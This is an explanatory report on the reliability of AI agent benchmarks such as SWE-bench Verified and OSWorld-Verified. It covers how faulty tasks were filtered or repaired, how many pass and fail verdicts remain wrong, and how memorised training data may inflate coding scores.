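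Frameworks led the best single model by 17 points in August 2025, but by only 4 points a year later. A framework can still help a weaker model considerably. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% alone and 81.5% in a framework built by the company Pointer, which also let the model act through code.

*OSWorld 2.0* cites a score of 83.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, but that score isn't among the verified results, which list the newer Claude Opus 5 at 83.4%. These two scores don't show which model is better, because the set-ups may have differed and each score has a standard error of about 2 points. Claude Fable 5's 2.6-point lead over Claude Opus 5, with one run each, is also too small to show which is better.

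### What it means to beat the human baseline

People in the 2024 study completed 267 of the 369 original tasks (72.36%). Among the verified results, a framework first exceeded this rate in December 2025, by less than a percentage point and with ten attempts per task. Models without a framework first exceeded it in April 2026. The best now score well above it, so they reach an accepted final state on short desktop tasks more often than the people in the study did.

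Those people were computer science students with basic computer skills who had never used the applications before, so their results suggest how well a capable beginner does rather than a professional. They succeeded on 85% of the tasks that took less than a minute, 81% of those that took one to three minutes and only 50% of those that took longer. Xie and colleagues treat the time as a measure of difficulty, but some tasks may have taken longer only because the students were learning the program. Epoch AI suspects that this explains many of the longest times.

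The students also attempted the tasks before the repairs, and some of their failures may have been due to ambiguous instructions or faulty checkers. People might well score higher on the current version. XLANG Lab nevertheless compared the 2025 agents with the old figure and wrote that CoACT-1, at 60.76%, had reached 84.4% of human capability. That percentage is the agent's success rate on the repaired version divided by the students' rate on the original.

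People and agents could get the same score by succeeding at different tasks. In 2024, agents could easily monitor the processor for 30 seconds and report the results, which people found hard, but they struggled to remove the highlighting from a document, an easy task for people. The students' success rates varied little between kinds of software, from 70.5% to 75%, while GPT-4's ranged from 3.6% on office tasks to 26.5% on tasks in VS Code and GIMP when it used the accessibility tree. The newest agents fail far less often, but an overall score of 86% doesn't show whether the remaining failures are on tasks that any office worker could do.

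## How were broken tasks removed or repaired?

"Verified" refers to a different procedure in each benchmark. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had software developers review the original tasks, removed every task that any reviewer thought seriously unfair, and left the rest as they were. For OSWorld-Verified, XLANG Lab kept the tasks and fixed the faults that other people had reported. The main problem in both benchmarks was that an agent could do good work and still fail.

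### An unfair task

One of the original SWE-bench tasks, scikit-learn-14520, concerns a tool that turns text into numbers. A user reports that its `copy` setting has no effect and asks whether they are missing something. An agent could reasonably conclude that it should make the setting work.

The project's developers had decided to retire the setting instead. The hidden test uses `copy` and passes only if the program issues a warning that begins "'copy' param is unused and has been deprecated since version 0.22". An agent fails if it makes the setting work, or if it correctly guesses that the setting should be retired but words the warning differently. The developers settled on the wording in a discussion that the agent can't see, and OpenAI considers the task nearly impossible.

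Tests also sometimes failed whatever the agent had done, because the old software environments were hard to set up reliably. OpenAI and the SWE-bench team dealt with this separately from the faults in the issues and tests, by building new grading software that runs each task in a container, a sealed package with the right versions of everything the project needs.

### Three reviewers and the worst label

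OpenAI drew 1,699 of the 2,294 original tasks at random and had 93 developers with Python experience review them. The developers first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled. They weren't necessarily experts on the projects, but they had time to get to know the code.

OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* told them to judge the issue from its text alone, without following links or reading the discussion below it. They then looked at the gold patch and the hidden tests. Both judgements used a scale from 0 to 3:

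| Label | The issue | The tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It is clear what a solution must do | They accept every possible solution |
| 1 | There are gaps, but one sensible reading | They may reject some unusual solutions |
| 2 | It is vague, and success could mean several things | They may reject some perfectly reasonable solutions |
| 3 | It is almost impossible to understand without more information | They are too narrow or too broad, or check something else |

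The instructions use scikit-learn-14520 as an example of label 2 for the issue and label 3 for the tests.

Three developers reviewed each task. A label of 2 or 3 from any one of them was enough to remove it, as was any other major problem that a reviewer reported. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague issues and 61.1% for unfair tests, and the filter removed 68.3% in total. At least 31.1% of the tasks therefore had both faults (38.3 + 61.1 − 68.3), so a vague issue usually came with unfair tests. That makes sense, because the less an issue specifies, the more the tests depend on choices that only the original developers made.

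About 540 tasks passed review, and the draw for the final 500 left out only about 40 of them, so the reviewers' judgements determined almost all of the benchmark's content.

Judging each task by the worst label from its three reviewers makes it hard for a broken task to pass, but it also removes many sound ones. Suppose the reviewers err independently, and each spots a broken task 60% of the time and wrongly objects to a sound one 20% of the time. All three would miss a broken task only about 6% of the time (0.4³). A sound task would survive only if nobody objected, which would happen about 51% of the time (0.8³), so the filter would remove nearly half of the sound tasks. The true error rates are unknown. OpenAI accepted this risk and describes its filter as probably overzealous.

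The reviewers often disagreed. *SPICE* (Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2025) reports their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.41 for the tests and 0.24 for the clarity of the issues (0.21 in another part of the paper), both below the usual minimum of about 0.67 for trustworthy labels. Seven of the researchers then tried the same procedure on 840 tasks from SWE-Gym, a training collection built like SWE-bench. They spent about 882 hours on it over seven weeks and met regularly to settle disputes, but their agreement did not reach 0.67 in any week.

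Three reviewers accepted each of the 500 tasks, so low agreement between reviewers doesn't mean that the tasks are bad. But another 93 developers would probably have picked a noticeably different set. The work also took a lot of time. Oliva and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's campaign took some 2,265 hours, or about 27 minutes for each of the 5,097 reviews.

### Is the subset just easier?

GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI took as a sign that the original had underestimated the model. The score could also have risen because the filter disproportionately removed harder tasks, since 22% of the reviewed tasks would take a developer more than an hour, compared with 9% of the final 500.

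The smaller share of long tasks can explain only a little of the rise. Even if GPT-4o had solved none of the long tasks in the original, its 16% score would mean it solved 20.6% of the shorter ones (0.16 / 0.778). Raising the share of shorter tasks to 91% would then have lifted its score to 18.7%. If more of those shorter tasks also took under 15 minutes, that could have added somewhat more.

To test more directly whether the filter had only changed the mix of short and long tasks, OpenAI grouped the tasks by estimated time and compared success rates within each group, averaged over several scaffolds. If only the mix had changed, these rates would have stayed the same. They did stay roughly the same for SWE-bench Lite, whose makers had chosen easier tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, success rates rose within the groups as well, most clearly in the two groups under an hour, which contain most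 of the tasks. The evidence for longer tasks is much weaker, because there are only 45 of them and OpenAI ran each scaffold once.

This rules out the simplest objection, but it doesn't show that the removed tasks were impossible. When an issue was hopelessly ambiguous, OpenAI told reviewers to imagine that its requirements had been clarified and to estimate the time needed for only the remaining work. A vague issue with a five-line fix could therefore count as a 15-minute task, even if finding out what the user wanted was the hard part. Removing such tasks raises the success rate within the group whether they were impossible or merely required good judgement.

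Some of the tasks that OpenAI removed were probably solvable. GPT-4o scored 16% before the removals and 33.2% on the 31.7% of tasks that were kept, so the kept tasks account for only 10.5 of the 16 points. The other 5.5 points would have come from the removed tasks, of which GPT-4o would have solved about 8%. If all the removed tasks had been impossible, it would have scored about 50% on the kept ones. This is a rough estimate because it assumes that the two scores come from comparable runs, and a few of the passes on removed tasks may have been due to luck or memorised solutions.

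Still, many tasks that look hard are broken. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used two language models to audit SWE-Gym. They counted a test as unfair only if they ran an alternative fix, the test rejected it, and at least one of the models considered the fix a reasonable reading of the issue. In one sample, 74% of the tasks that a small model never solved in eight attempts had an unfair test, compared with 20% of the tasks it sometimes solved. When the researchers added the missing requirement to the issue, the same model solved the repaired tasks about two more times in eight attempts, and one task went from zero successes to seven after they added a single sentence.

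OpenAI's filter probably did two things: it mostly corrected an unfairly low score, and it also removed some tasks that were difficult because they were unclear. As Brand and Denain point out, the remaining tasks are a biased sample of programming work, in which someone has already described the problem clearly. A high score on them is poor evidence that an agent can work out what an unclear request means.

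### How XLANG Lab repaired OSWorld

XLANG Lab spent more than 400 hours on four rounds of checks before releasing OSWorld in 2024. Outside institutions, including OpenAI, Anthropic, ByteDance and Moonshot AI, still found about 300 problems, and roughly ten people spent two months fixing them.

Some tasks broke because websites changed. The car rental site Rentalcars.com, for example, changed how its pages load. Checkers that look for a particular element in a page's code can mark correct work as wrong after such a change. XLANG rewrote the code that reads pages and made some checkers use the page's address instead, which a redesign is less likely to affect. When a site blocked automated visitors, the team sometimes moved the task to another site, for example by replacing the ticket seller SeatGeek with Ticketek.

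Other tasks had ambiguous instructions. Some didn't make clear, for example, whether the agent could download an image with a web browser, which is easy, or had to do it inside the image editor GIMP, which is impossible. That left it unclear whether the correct answer was to do the task or to say it couldn't be done. XLANG added limits to the instructions, such as "without launching separate web browser".

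In other cases the instructions were acceptable but the checker accepted too few answers. One task asks the agent to join two CSV files, which are plain-text tables, without specifying whether to keep the row of column names at the top of the second file. XLANG added more reference solutions and gave full marks for a match with any of them.

Timing faults could spoil a task before the agent had done anything. In one task, the agent has to copy a screenshot to the cursor's position in a document. A set-up script opens the document and presses the down arrow eight times to put the cursor on the ninth line. If the word processor was still loading when the script pressed the keys, the cursor ended up in the wrong place. The repaired script waits for the file to open before it continues.

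XLANG preferred to change the checker rather than the task, to preserve continuity with earlier scores, and says that it rewrote instructions only when it had to. If only the checker changes, the agent still gets the same request in the same starting state, so old and new runs are at least attempts at the same task. A new instruction may make the agent behave differently.

The continuity is limited, however. A more tolerant checker raises scores even if agents haven't improved. For some documents, XLANG also replaced the pass-or-fail verdict with a score between 0 and 1, so an agent can gain points on those tasks without finishing more of them. Epoch AI's finding that the update changed most instructions is hard to reconcile with XLANG's account. Perhaps many of the edits were small clarifications that XLANG didn't regard as changes to the task. XLANG tells users to compare new results only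 with other new results.

Users who found a fault in a task had little reason to report it, and some quietly changed tasks on their own computers to get higher scores. Their results were then no longer comparable with anyone else's. To prevent this, XLANG set up a shared platform and offers to run agents itself.

### WebArena Verified

WebArena is a set of 812 tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop, a forum and the code-management site GitLab. *WebArena Verified* presents a corrected version. The team reviewed every task, as OpenAI's developers had done with their sample, but repaired the faulty ones, as XLANG had.

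Many of the old checkers only looked for certain words in the agent's answer. The new version requires answers in a fixed format, and its checker converts dates, prices and names to a standard form before comparing them. An agent asked for monthly order counts can therefore write "Jan" or "January". For the one agent the team tested, the new version marked about 11% fewer correct results as failed.

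The team also tightened some checks. *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, a guide to the benchmark from the software company ServiceNow, describes an agent that is asked to look up some data but only opens the page that contains it. The old checker passed this agent because it had reached the right page, but the new one fails it for not retrieving the data.

WebArena Verified also makes changes easier to trace. Each task has a revision number, and each result records the benchmark's version along with checksums, which are short codes calculated from the checker's program and the task file. If either file changes, its checksum changes, so readers can tell whether two scores come from the same tests. The name "OSWorld" is a less reliable guide to the version used because, as Epoch AI notes, even recent publications often use it for the repaired version.

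The repairs have caused some new problems. Some of the new checkers look for a particular request sent by a web browser, which doesn't suit agents that use a site's programming interface. For a comparison that included such an agent, *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) combined the revised instructions with some of the old checkers, creating another variant of the benchmark. The benchmark has also decayed despite using copies of websites. *Web$hell* (2026) reports results on only 789 tasks because the copy of Wikipedia that the other 23 require could no longer be downloaded.

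### What filtering and repairing cost

Removing broken tasks keeps old results usable. OpenAI didn't change the tasks it kept, so anyone who has an old agent's result on each original task can calculate its score on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The remaining differences come from the new grading environment. Repairing a task means someone has to run the old agent on it again, or at least regrade its saved work.

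The filter removed a larger share of long tasks than of short ones, including about 330 tasks of more than an hour. Losing them makes it much harder to measure how agents handle long work, so repairing some of them might have been worthwhile.

Repairing a coding task is difficult, though, because the issue and the tests have to match. One repair is to add the missing requirement to the issue. In scikit-learn-14520, the agent would be told to retire the setting and given the exact warning text. That would make the task fair but much less interesting, since the agent would no longer have to decide what to do about the setting. Another is to loosen the tests. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) uses a language model to do this with as few changes as possible. The new tests must accept every fix that passed the old ones and still reject the unrepaired code, and the model can declare a task beyond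 repair. Loosening the tests probably wouldn't be enough for scikit-learn-14520, because the issue doesn't specify whether to retire the setting or make it work, and a test that accepted any warning would still fail an agent that made it work.

The success rate of repairs varies widely. Zhang and colleagues repaired SWE-Gym tasks by adding requirements to the issues, and almost always left the tests alone. A repair counted only if the new text didn't give away the solution and the task then passed the full audit, and 184 of 588 attempts met these conditions. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89. Its 23 engineers spent 404 hours judging problems that automated reviewers had flagged, and they tested each repair by having the task solved again without access to the original solution. The two projects had different tasks and standards, so their success rates aren't directly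 comparable, but the second suggests that people can repair most faulty coding tasks if software does the first round of checking.

Filtering OSWorld's tasks once would not have been enough, because about a tenth of them depend on live websites and can break at any time. XLANG advises others to monitor tasks continuously, build simulated websites where possible and set aside much more time for maintenance. Filtering suits SWE-bench better because its tasks use fixed copies of old code.

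Both campaigns looked mainly for correct work that the checker had marked as failed. In OpenAI's instructions, the question about tests is under the heading "False Negatives", and tests that are too broad come up only in the description of label 3. XLANG relied on outside reports, many from companies that build agents. These companies are likely to notice when their agent does a task correctly but is marked as failed, and they have less reason to investigate an undeserved pass. Many of XLANG's repairs also made checkers more tolerant of different colours, fonts and formulas, which can also let wrong answers pass.

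## How many verdicts are still wrong?

Neither campaign caught every error. In early 2026 OpenAI re-examined the SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model kept failing and concluded that most of them were unfair. Other researchers looked for faulty fixes that passed and found many.

### Good fixes that fail

OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times and picked 138 tasks that the model didn't solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, twice as many as in 2024, and another team checked every problem they reported. The reviewers found that 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible for any model or person to solve.

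In 49 of the tasks (35.5%), the tests are what OpenAI calls narrow, because they enforce implementation details that the issue doesn't mention. In 26 tasks (18.8%), the tests are too wide, because they check for features the issue didn't ask for. The other seven (5.1%) have miscellaneous faults.

The task pylint-4551 has a narrow test. It concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's structure. A user complains that pyreverse ignores type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The project's developers put part of their solution in a new function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden test file starts by importing that function by name. If the agent's solution has no such function, Python stops with an error before running any of the tests, and the agent fails even if its diagrams are perfect. SWE-bench was supposed to exclude tasks of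 exactly this kind, but three reviewers later accepted this one.

The hidden tests for sympy-18199 check more than the agent is asked to fix. The function `nthroot_mod` looks for numbers whose *n*th power leaves a given remainder after division by *p*. According to the issue, it misses the answer 0 when the remainder is 0. The developers' pull request fixed this and two other reported problems, and the tests cover all three, but the agent gets a description of only the missing 0. OpenAI found that models often fixed that problem correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

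The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that o3 had trouble with. OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a sample chosen for its failures shows how tasks go wrong, but not how common the faults are in the whole benchmark. The 82 tasks found to be faulty make up 16.4% of the 500. Others may be faulty too, because some of the unaudited tasks could have narrow tests that o3's solutions happened to satisfy.

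An agent can still score above 83.6% by passing some of the faulty tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, in one case using details of Django's release notes from its training data. An agent can also pass by guessing a function's name or fixing more than the issue asks for. Claude Opus 5 scored 97% in Vals AI's runs, which leaves 15 failures, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty tasks. Either the reviewers were too pessimistic about many of them, or newer models have information about these tasks that the issues don't contain.

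Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10% for the benchmark. By September 2026 it had labelled the benchmark "Flawed".

### Why faulty tasks matter more as agents improve

A few dozen faulty tasks make up only a small share of a weak agent's failures, because it also fails many sound tasks, but they can account for most of a strong agent's failures. The table shows this effect if no agent could pass the 82 faulty tasks and the other 418 were sound.

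| Sound tasks solved | Score on all 500 | Failures on sound tasks | Share of failures due to faulty tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 33% | 251 | 25% |
| 80% | 67% | 84 | 50% |
| 97% | 81% | 13 | 87% |

The first row roughly matches GPT-4o's score in August 2024, and the last row roughly matches the best scores of early 2026. An agent in the last row that learned to solve every sound task would gain only 2.5 points. To score higher, it would have to pass faulty tasks, which takes luck, a good guess or prior knowledge rather than more skill at fixing code.

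Agents do pass some of the faulty tasks, so the division isn't exact. But scores of 88% and 95% differ by only 35 tasks, and that difference could come largely from tasks where the right answer depends on something the agent was never told. Scores in this range are therefore poor evidence of which model is better at fixing bugs.

The same effect explains why OpenAI found such a high rate of faults. A strong model's failures include a higher proportion of broken tasks than a random sample of tasks would. This proportion will therefore differ for every model, and auditors will have to repeat their checks as models improve.

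### Wrong fixes that pass

In one sympy task, creating a point with real coordinates while automatic simplification is off wrongly raises an error saying that imaginary coordinates are not permitted. One agent removed the error by skipping the check for imaginary coordinates whenever simplification is off, and it passed. But with simplification off, sympy now also accepts points that do have imaginary coordinates, and none of the hidden tests detects this.

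In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined 877 patches with which three agents had passed SWE-bench Verified tasks. They first ran all of each project's tests, not just those in the test files that the pull request changed. Excluding failures that concerned only coding style, 68 of the patches broke something that worked with the gold patch, and the agents' scores fell by 3.8 to 5.2 points. Evaluators could prevent these wrong passes by running more of the existing tests.

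Some wrong passes came from the benchmark's parser rather than from the tests themselves. The parser is a small program that extracts each test's name and result from the text that the tests print. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that it sometimes mistook other text for a test's name. In one Django task, it recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as a test. Such mistakes affected the test lists for 271 of the 500 tasks. Correcting them exposed 79 wrong passes among the agents on the leaderboard.

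A project's own tests can't catch mistakes that its developers never thought of, so several groups have used language models to write more. *UTBoost* used GPT-4o to write new tests, and two researchers reviewed every case in which the gold patch and an agent's patch gave different results. They found 26 tasks with insufficient tests. Of the 584 patches that had passed those tasks, 92 were wrong. Parser errors brought the total to 169 wrong passes, and correcting these changed the leaderboard positions of 11 of the 45 agents. Scores changed little, with the leading agent falling from 55.0% to 53.6%.

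*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a more aggressive method, which had a much larger effect. GPT-5 first wrote tests for code near the repair that the existing tests never ran. It then wrote deliberately faulty variants of the gold patch that still passed, and tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously passing patches from the 30 best agents on the leaderboard at the end of 2025. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

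Some of these patches may not have deserved rejection. One task in *SWE-ABS* asks for a change in how Django passes a password to a database program. The gold patch first converts the password to text. The original test tries only the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. They fail the new test, which uses a password that isn't text, such as a number. But the issue, at least as the paper summarises it, doesn't mention such passwords. Reviewers might disagree about whether the conversion is an obvious precaution or an incidental detail of the gold patch.

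Extra tests can easily become too narrow, the flaw that OpenAI criticised. *SWE-ABS* reports that an inspection of its new tests found that those for 53 of the 500 tasks required behaviour specific to the gold patch. The researchers corrected these tests before calculating the results above. The paper calls this a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but the figure is the share of tasks that had an over-strict new test, not the share of good patches that the final tests reject, which remains unknown.

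Wang and colleagues tried to separate real mistakes from harmless differences. They had a language model write tests that would pass with the gold patch and fail with the agent's, or the reverse, and it succeeded for 260 of the 877 patches. The researchers inspected 77 of these and judged 22 wrong and 4 right. They couldn't decide about the other 51 because the issue didn't specify how the program should behave in the disputed case. From this they estimated that about 11% of all the passing patches were wrong. If all the undecided patches were also wrong, the figure would be about 31%.

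An older and simpler approach is to read the patches. *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) compared the passing patches of an early GPT-4 agent with the gold patches. On SWE-bench Verified, it classified 14 of 112 as incorrect and another 11 as incomplete.

The main results for SWE-bench Verified differ widely:

| Source of the judgement | Passing patches | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|
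| Aleithan and colleagues, October 2024: comparison by hand | 112 from one agent | 22% |
| Wang and colleagues, March 2025: all of the project's tests | 877 from three agents | 7.8% |
| Wang and colleagues, March 2025: estimate from an inspected sample | The same 877 | About 11% |
| *UTBoost*, June 2025: added tests, as rerun for *SWE-ABS* | 11,041 from 30 agents | 1.0% |
| *SWE-ABS*, March 2026: added tests | The same 11,041 | 19.8% |

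One set of added tests rejected 1% of 11,041 patches and another rejected almost 20% of the same patches, so the measured error rate depends heavily on how hard the researchers looked and what they counted as an error. *SWE-Proof* (2026) reports a rate of 26.8%, but it counts a patch as wrong whenever a new test passes with the gold patch and fails with the agent's. That rate is close to the 29.6% of patches that Wang and colleagues found behaved differently from the gold patch, most of which they couldn't classify as wrong.

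The estimate of about 11% is the most useful of these because the researchers checked the patches against what the issue required. But it comes from a small sample and from agents of late 2024 and early 2025, and newer models may write more complete fixes. If the rate held for an agent that scores 80% today, about 44 of its 400 passes would be wrong, and it would have fixed about 71% of the bugs properly. Some of its 100 failures might be good fixes that a faulty test rejected, which would raise the 71%. Nobody knows how many, since a faulty test rejects bad fixes as well as good ones.

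Wrong passes also affect rankings, though the effect is easy to exaggerate. With the *SWE-ABS* tests, all 30 agents changed rank, and the leader fell to fifth. But the top five had been within 2.4 points of one another on the old tests, so rerunning those tests might also have reordered them.

### Verdicts on desktop and web tasks

For computer use, the best evidence is an audit of 150 runs that benchmarks had scored as failures, reported in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026). Of these runs, 57 came from OSWorld-Verified and the rest from four web-task benchmarks. Two language models examined every run, including the screenshots. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the runs, including all those on which the models disagreed.

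In 23 of the 150 runs (15.3%), the recorded failure was wrong. The agent had done the task correctly in 16 of them, and in the other seven the task was impossible or the environment was broken. With a sample of this size, the true share could plausibly be between 10% and 22%.

On OSWorld, 10 of the 57 verdicts were wrong. In eight cases, the checker rejected a valid solution. The other two were due to a broken task. In one task, for example, the agent is asked about the computer's battery level, but the virtual machine has no battery. This wasn't one of the benchmark's deliberately impossible tasks, and the July 2025 repairs had evidently missed it.

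Faults varied by benchmark. On AssistantBench, which uses live websites, five of 23 runs failed because of problems such as a broken search engine or a page that required visitors to prove they were human. On WorkArena, where the checker looks up records in a business database, the reviewers found no wrong verdicts in 24 runs. These samples are too small for exact comparisons. The uncertainty range for OSWorld alone is roughly 10% to 29%.

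The reviewers also disagreed with one another. On the 104 runs that all of them reviewed, one model judged 7.7% of the verdicts wrong, while one group of people judged 20.2% wrong. The other model and the other group both put the share at 13.5%. Without screenshots, the models identified only about half as many correct runs that the checker had rejected. Many published records of agents' runs lack screenshots, which makes this kind of error hard to find afterwards.

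These percentages are shares of failures, not of all tasks. If an agent scores 80% on OSWorld and 14% of its failures were really successes, as in this sample, it actually succeeded on about 83% of tasks. The share may well be higher for the best agents, because they fail fewer of the sound tasks.

Wrong passes would lower the true rate, but Dong and colleagues sampled only failures and so couldn't detect any. They leave an audit of passes to future work. It would be worth doing because many of the 2025 repairs to OSWorld made the checkers more tolerant. Without it, nobody can tell whether OSWorld scores are too low or too high overall.

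### The replacement had the same faults

When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI models, had released this benchmark in 2025. Its public part has 731 tasks in Python, JavaScript, TypeScript and Go. The gold patches are much larger, changing an average of 107 lines across four files. Scale AI took the code from projects with strict copyleft licences to reduce the risk that models had trained on it. It also added requirements and the names of functions that the tests use to the task descriptions, which should prevent failures like the one in pylint.

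The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then examined this benchmark too, and published the results in July 2026 as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated each one by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five engineers judged each flagged task, and 249 were found to be broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation.

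Many of the faults were familiar, such as tests that enforce unstated details and descriptions that leave out something the tests require. Some descriptions pointed the agent towards the wrong behaviour, and some tests were so weak that an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers considered weak tests the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, against 4.1% in the review by AI agents. Even 9.4% may be too low, because people looked only at tasks that the filter had flagged. *SWE-ABS* also tried its method on 150 of the tasks. The agents' scores fell by 16.5 points on average, slightly more than on SWE-bench Verified, so making the benchmark harder evidently didn't make its tests stricter.

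Agents can pass tasks that this audit counts as broken. The best agent's score of 80.3% means it passed 587 tasks. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. If only 200 are broken, it must have passed at least 56 of them. Some of these passes are probably incomplete solutions that met weak tests, and others may be lucky or informed guesses. Removing the broken tasks could therefore raise or lower an agent's score.

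OpenAI has an interest in the outcome of these audits because its models compete on both benchmarks. When it abandoned SWE-bench Verified, a model from Anthropic, its main rival, had the highest score. OpenAI had also chosen which tasks to audit by looking at its own model's failures, so it was likely to find faults that had lowered that model's score and unlikely to find any that had raised it.

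The faults are real. Anyone can open the pylint test file and see that it imports a function that isn't mentioned in the issue. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* repaired or discarded about two-thirds of the original 731 tasks, although some repairs may have been minor. The exact number of faulty tasks is less certain, because it depends on where a reviewer draws the line between a difficult task and an unfair one. OpenAI's two reviews of the same 286 tasks differed by 49 tasks.

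## Can an agent pass by memory or by a shortcut?

An agent can get a pass it hasn't earned in three ways. The solution may have been in the model's training data, the agent may find the solution during the run, or the checker may accept something other than the requested work. Most of the evidence concerns training data, because SWE-bench's issues and fixes were on public websites before the benchmark was made.

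### What models remember

In early 2026 OpenAI tested whether models remember SWE-bench Verified tasks. For each task, GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It had the task's description, the gold patch and the hidden tests, and it had 15 turns to draw out details it hadn't mentioned itself, with the option to change its approach after each answer. A judge model graded each answer from "none" to "strong" by how much it revealed, and another judge checked the strong cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't given too much away.

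All three models had memorized details of some of the tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, given only the identifier of one Django task, reproduced details of the description and the fix, including the line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment that a fix to the astronomy library Astropy had deleted.

The task django-11451 asks for a change to Django's login code so that it doesn't query the database when there is no username. Given the task's identifier and part of one sentence, GPT-5.2 named the right file and function and produced the new condition, `if username is None or password is None`. OpenAI describes this as the exact gold patch, but the model put the condition a few lines too early. The real fix first checks whether the caller has supplied the username under another label. The recalled version returns before this check, which would break some logins and might well fail the hidden tests,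 so remembering this much of a patch may not be enough to pass.

In django-14725, the hidden tests use an option named `edit_only`, which isn't explicitly requested in the issue. GPT-5.2 solved the task, and its recorded reasoning includes the idea that Django may have added this option around version 4.1. That information apparently came from Django's release notes, which could have been in its training data even if SWE-bench was not. OpenAI gives this as an example of why it became suspicious about the 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved.

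### Why recall doesn't tell us how many points memory adds

Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, but the effect of memory could be smaller or larger than that. It could be smaller because GPT-5.2 may have solved some of them by a lucky guess, and larger because it may also have used memory on fair tasks.

Memory adds a point only when the agent would otherwise have failed. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, showed models the issues piece by piece and had human experts judge whether the answers contained details that the models hadn't yet been given. Each model showed some prior knowledge of more than 65% of the tasks, and for more than 18% it could recall part of the patch or the tests. Suppose a model remembers the fixes for 90 of the 500 tasks. If it could have solved half of those without remembering them, memory adds at most 45 passes, or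 9 points. If it could have solved 90% of them, memory adds at most 9 passes, or less than 2 points. (Faulty tests make memory more valuable, because skill can't supply a detail that the issue leaves out.)

An interview also differs from an ordinary run because GPT-5 had the answer and repeatedly prompted the model for it, which doesn't happen when an agent is repairing code. But a fix may influence a model that can't recite it. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks produced strong evidence, so its examples show that contamination exists but not how common it is.

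Direct checks for leaked data are rare because most companies keep their training data secret. *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) cites one by Zhou and colleagues, who searched the training data of StarCoder, an open coding model, and found leaked data for 10.6% of SWE-bench Verified. The figure for the latest commercial models could be very different.

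### Naming the faulty file without seeing the code

An agent has to find the right file before it can repair a bug. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models only the issue and the project's name and asked them to name that file. OpenAI's o3 was right on 76% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, 69% of a sample of other SWE-bench tasks, 59% of mostly newer issues from the same projects, and 55% of issues from seven other popular projects, including numpy and pandas. Some issues mention the file's location, but excluding those hardly changed the gap between SWE-bench Verified and the seven other projects (70% against 47%).

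Liang and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised both particular tasks and the 12 projects in general. The evidence is stronger for memorisation of the projects. Projects add and move files over the years, so a model trained on old code will naturally be better at finding files in old versions. The drop from 76% to 69% could also have a cause other than memorisation, since OpenAI's reviewers had removed the vague issues from SWE-bench Verified, and a clear issue makes the file easier to guess.

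The researchers also deleted the functions that each fix had changed and asked models to write them again. They measured what share of the five-token sequences in each answer also occurred in the human version. For Claude Opus 4, the overlap was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 18.2% on newer tasks from the same projects. Much of the overlap probably comes from memory of the projects' code rather than of the fixes. Most of these functions existed before the fix, so a model could have memorised the faulty version, and the Claude models' answers were only about 2 to 6 percentage points closer to the repaired functions than to the faulty ones.

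Prathifkumar and colleagues ran a similar test on two older Claude models and compared SWE-bench Verified with two other sets of issues from popular Python projects, BeetleBox and SWE-rebench. These are the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

| What the model saw and had to name | SWE-bench Verified | BeetleBox | SWE-rebench, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue only; all changed files | 63.2% | 12.0% | 19.3% |
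| Issue only; at least one changed file | 71.0% | 44.6% | 38.5% |
| Issue and list of files; all changed files | 73.0% | 17.6% | 44.0% |
| Issue and list of files; at least one changed file | 82.4% | 59.8% | 81.7% |

Prathifkumar and colleagues emphasise the top row, where the model did three to five times as well on SWE-bench Verified as on the other two sets, and conclude that it had probably seen the tasks. But fixes in those two sets apparently change several files more often, and naming all of them is harder than naming one. In the last row, where the model had a list of the project's files, it found a correct one as often on SWE-rebench as on SWE-bench Verified. This suggests that on the newer tasks it mainly lacked knowledge of which files existed. That doesn't explain the whole gap, because its results on BeetleBox stayed lower even with the list.

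None of these tests measures how many bugs an agent can fix. In a normal run, an agent can list and search the files, so knowing their names in advance saves steps more often than it determines whether the agent fixes the bug.

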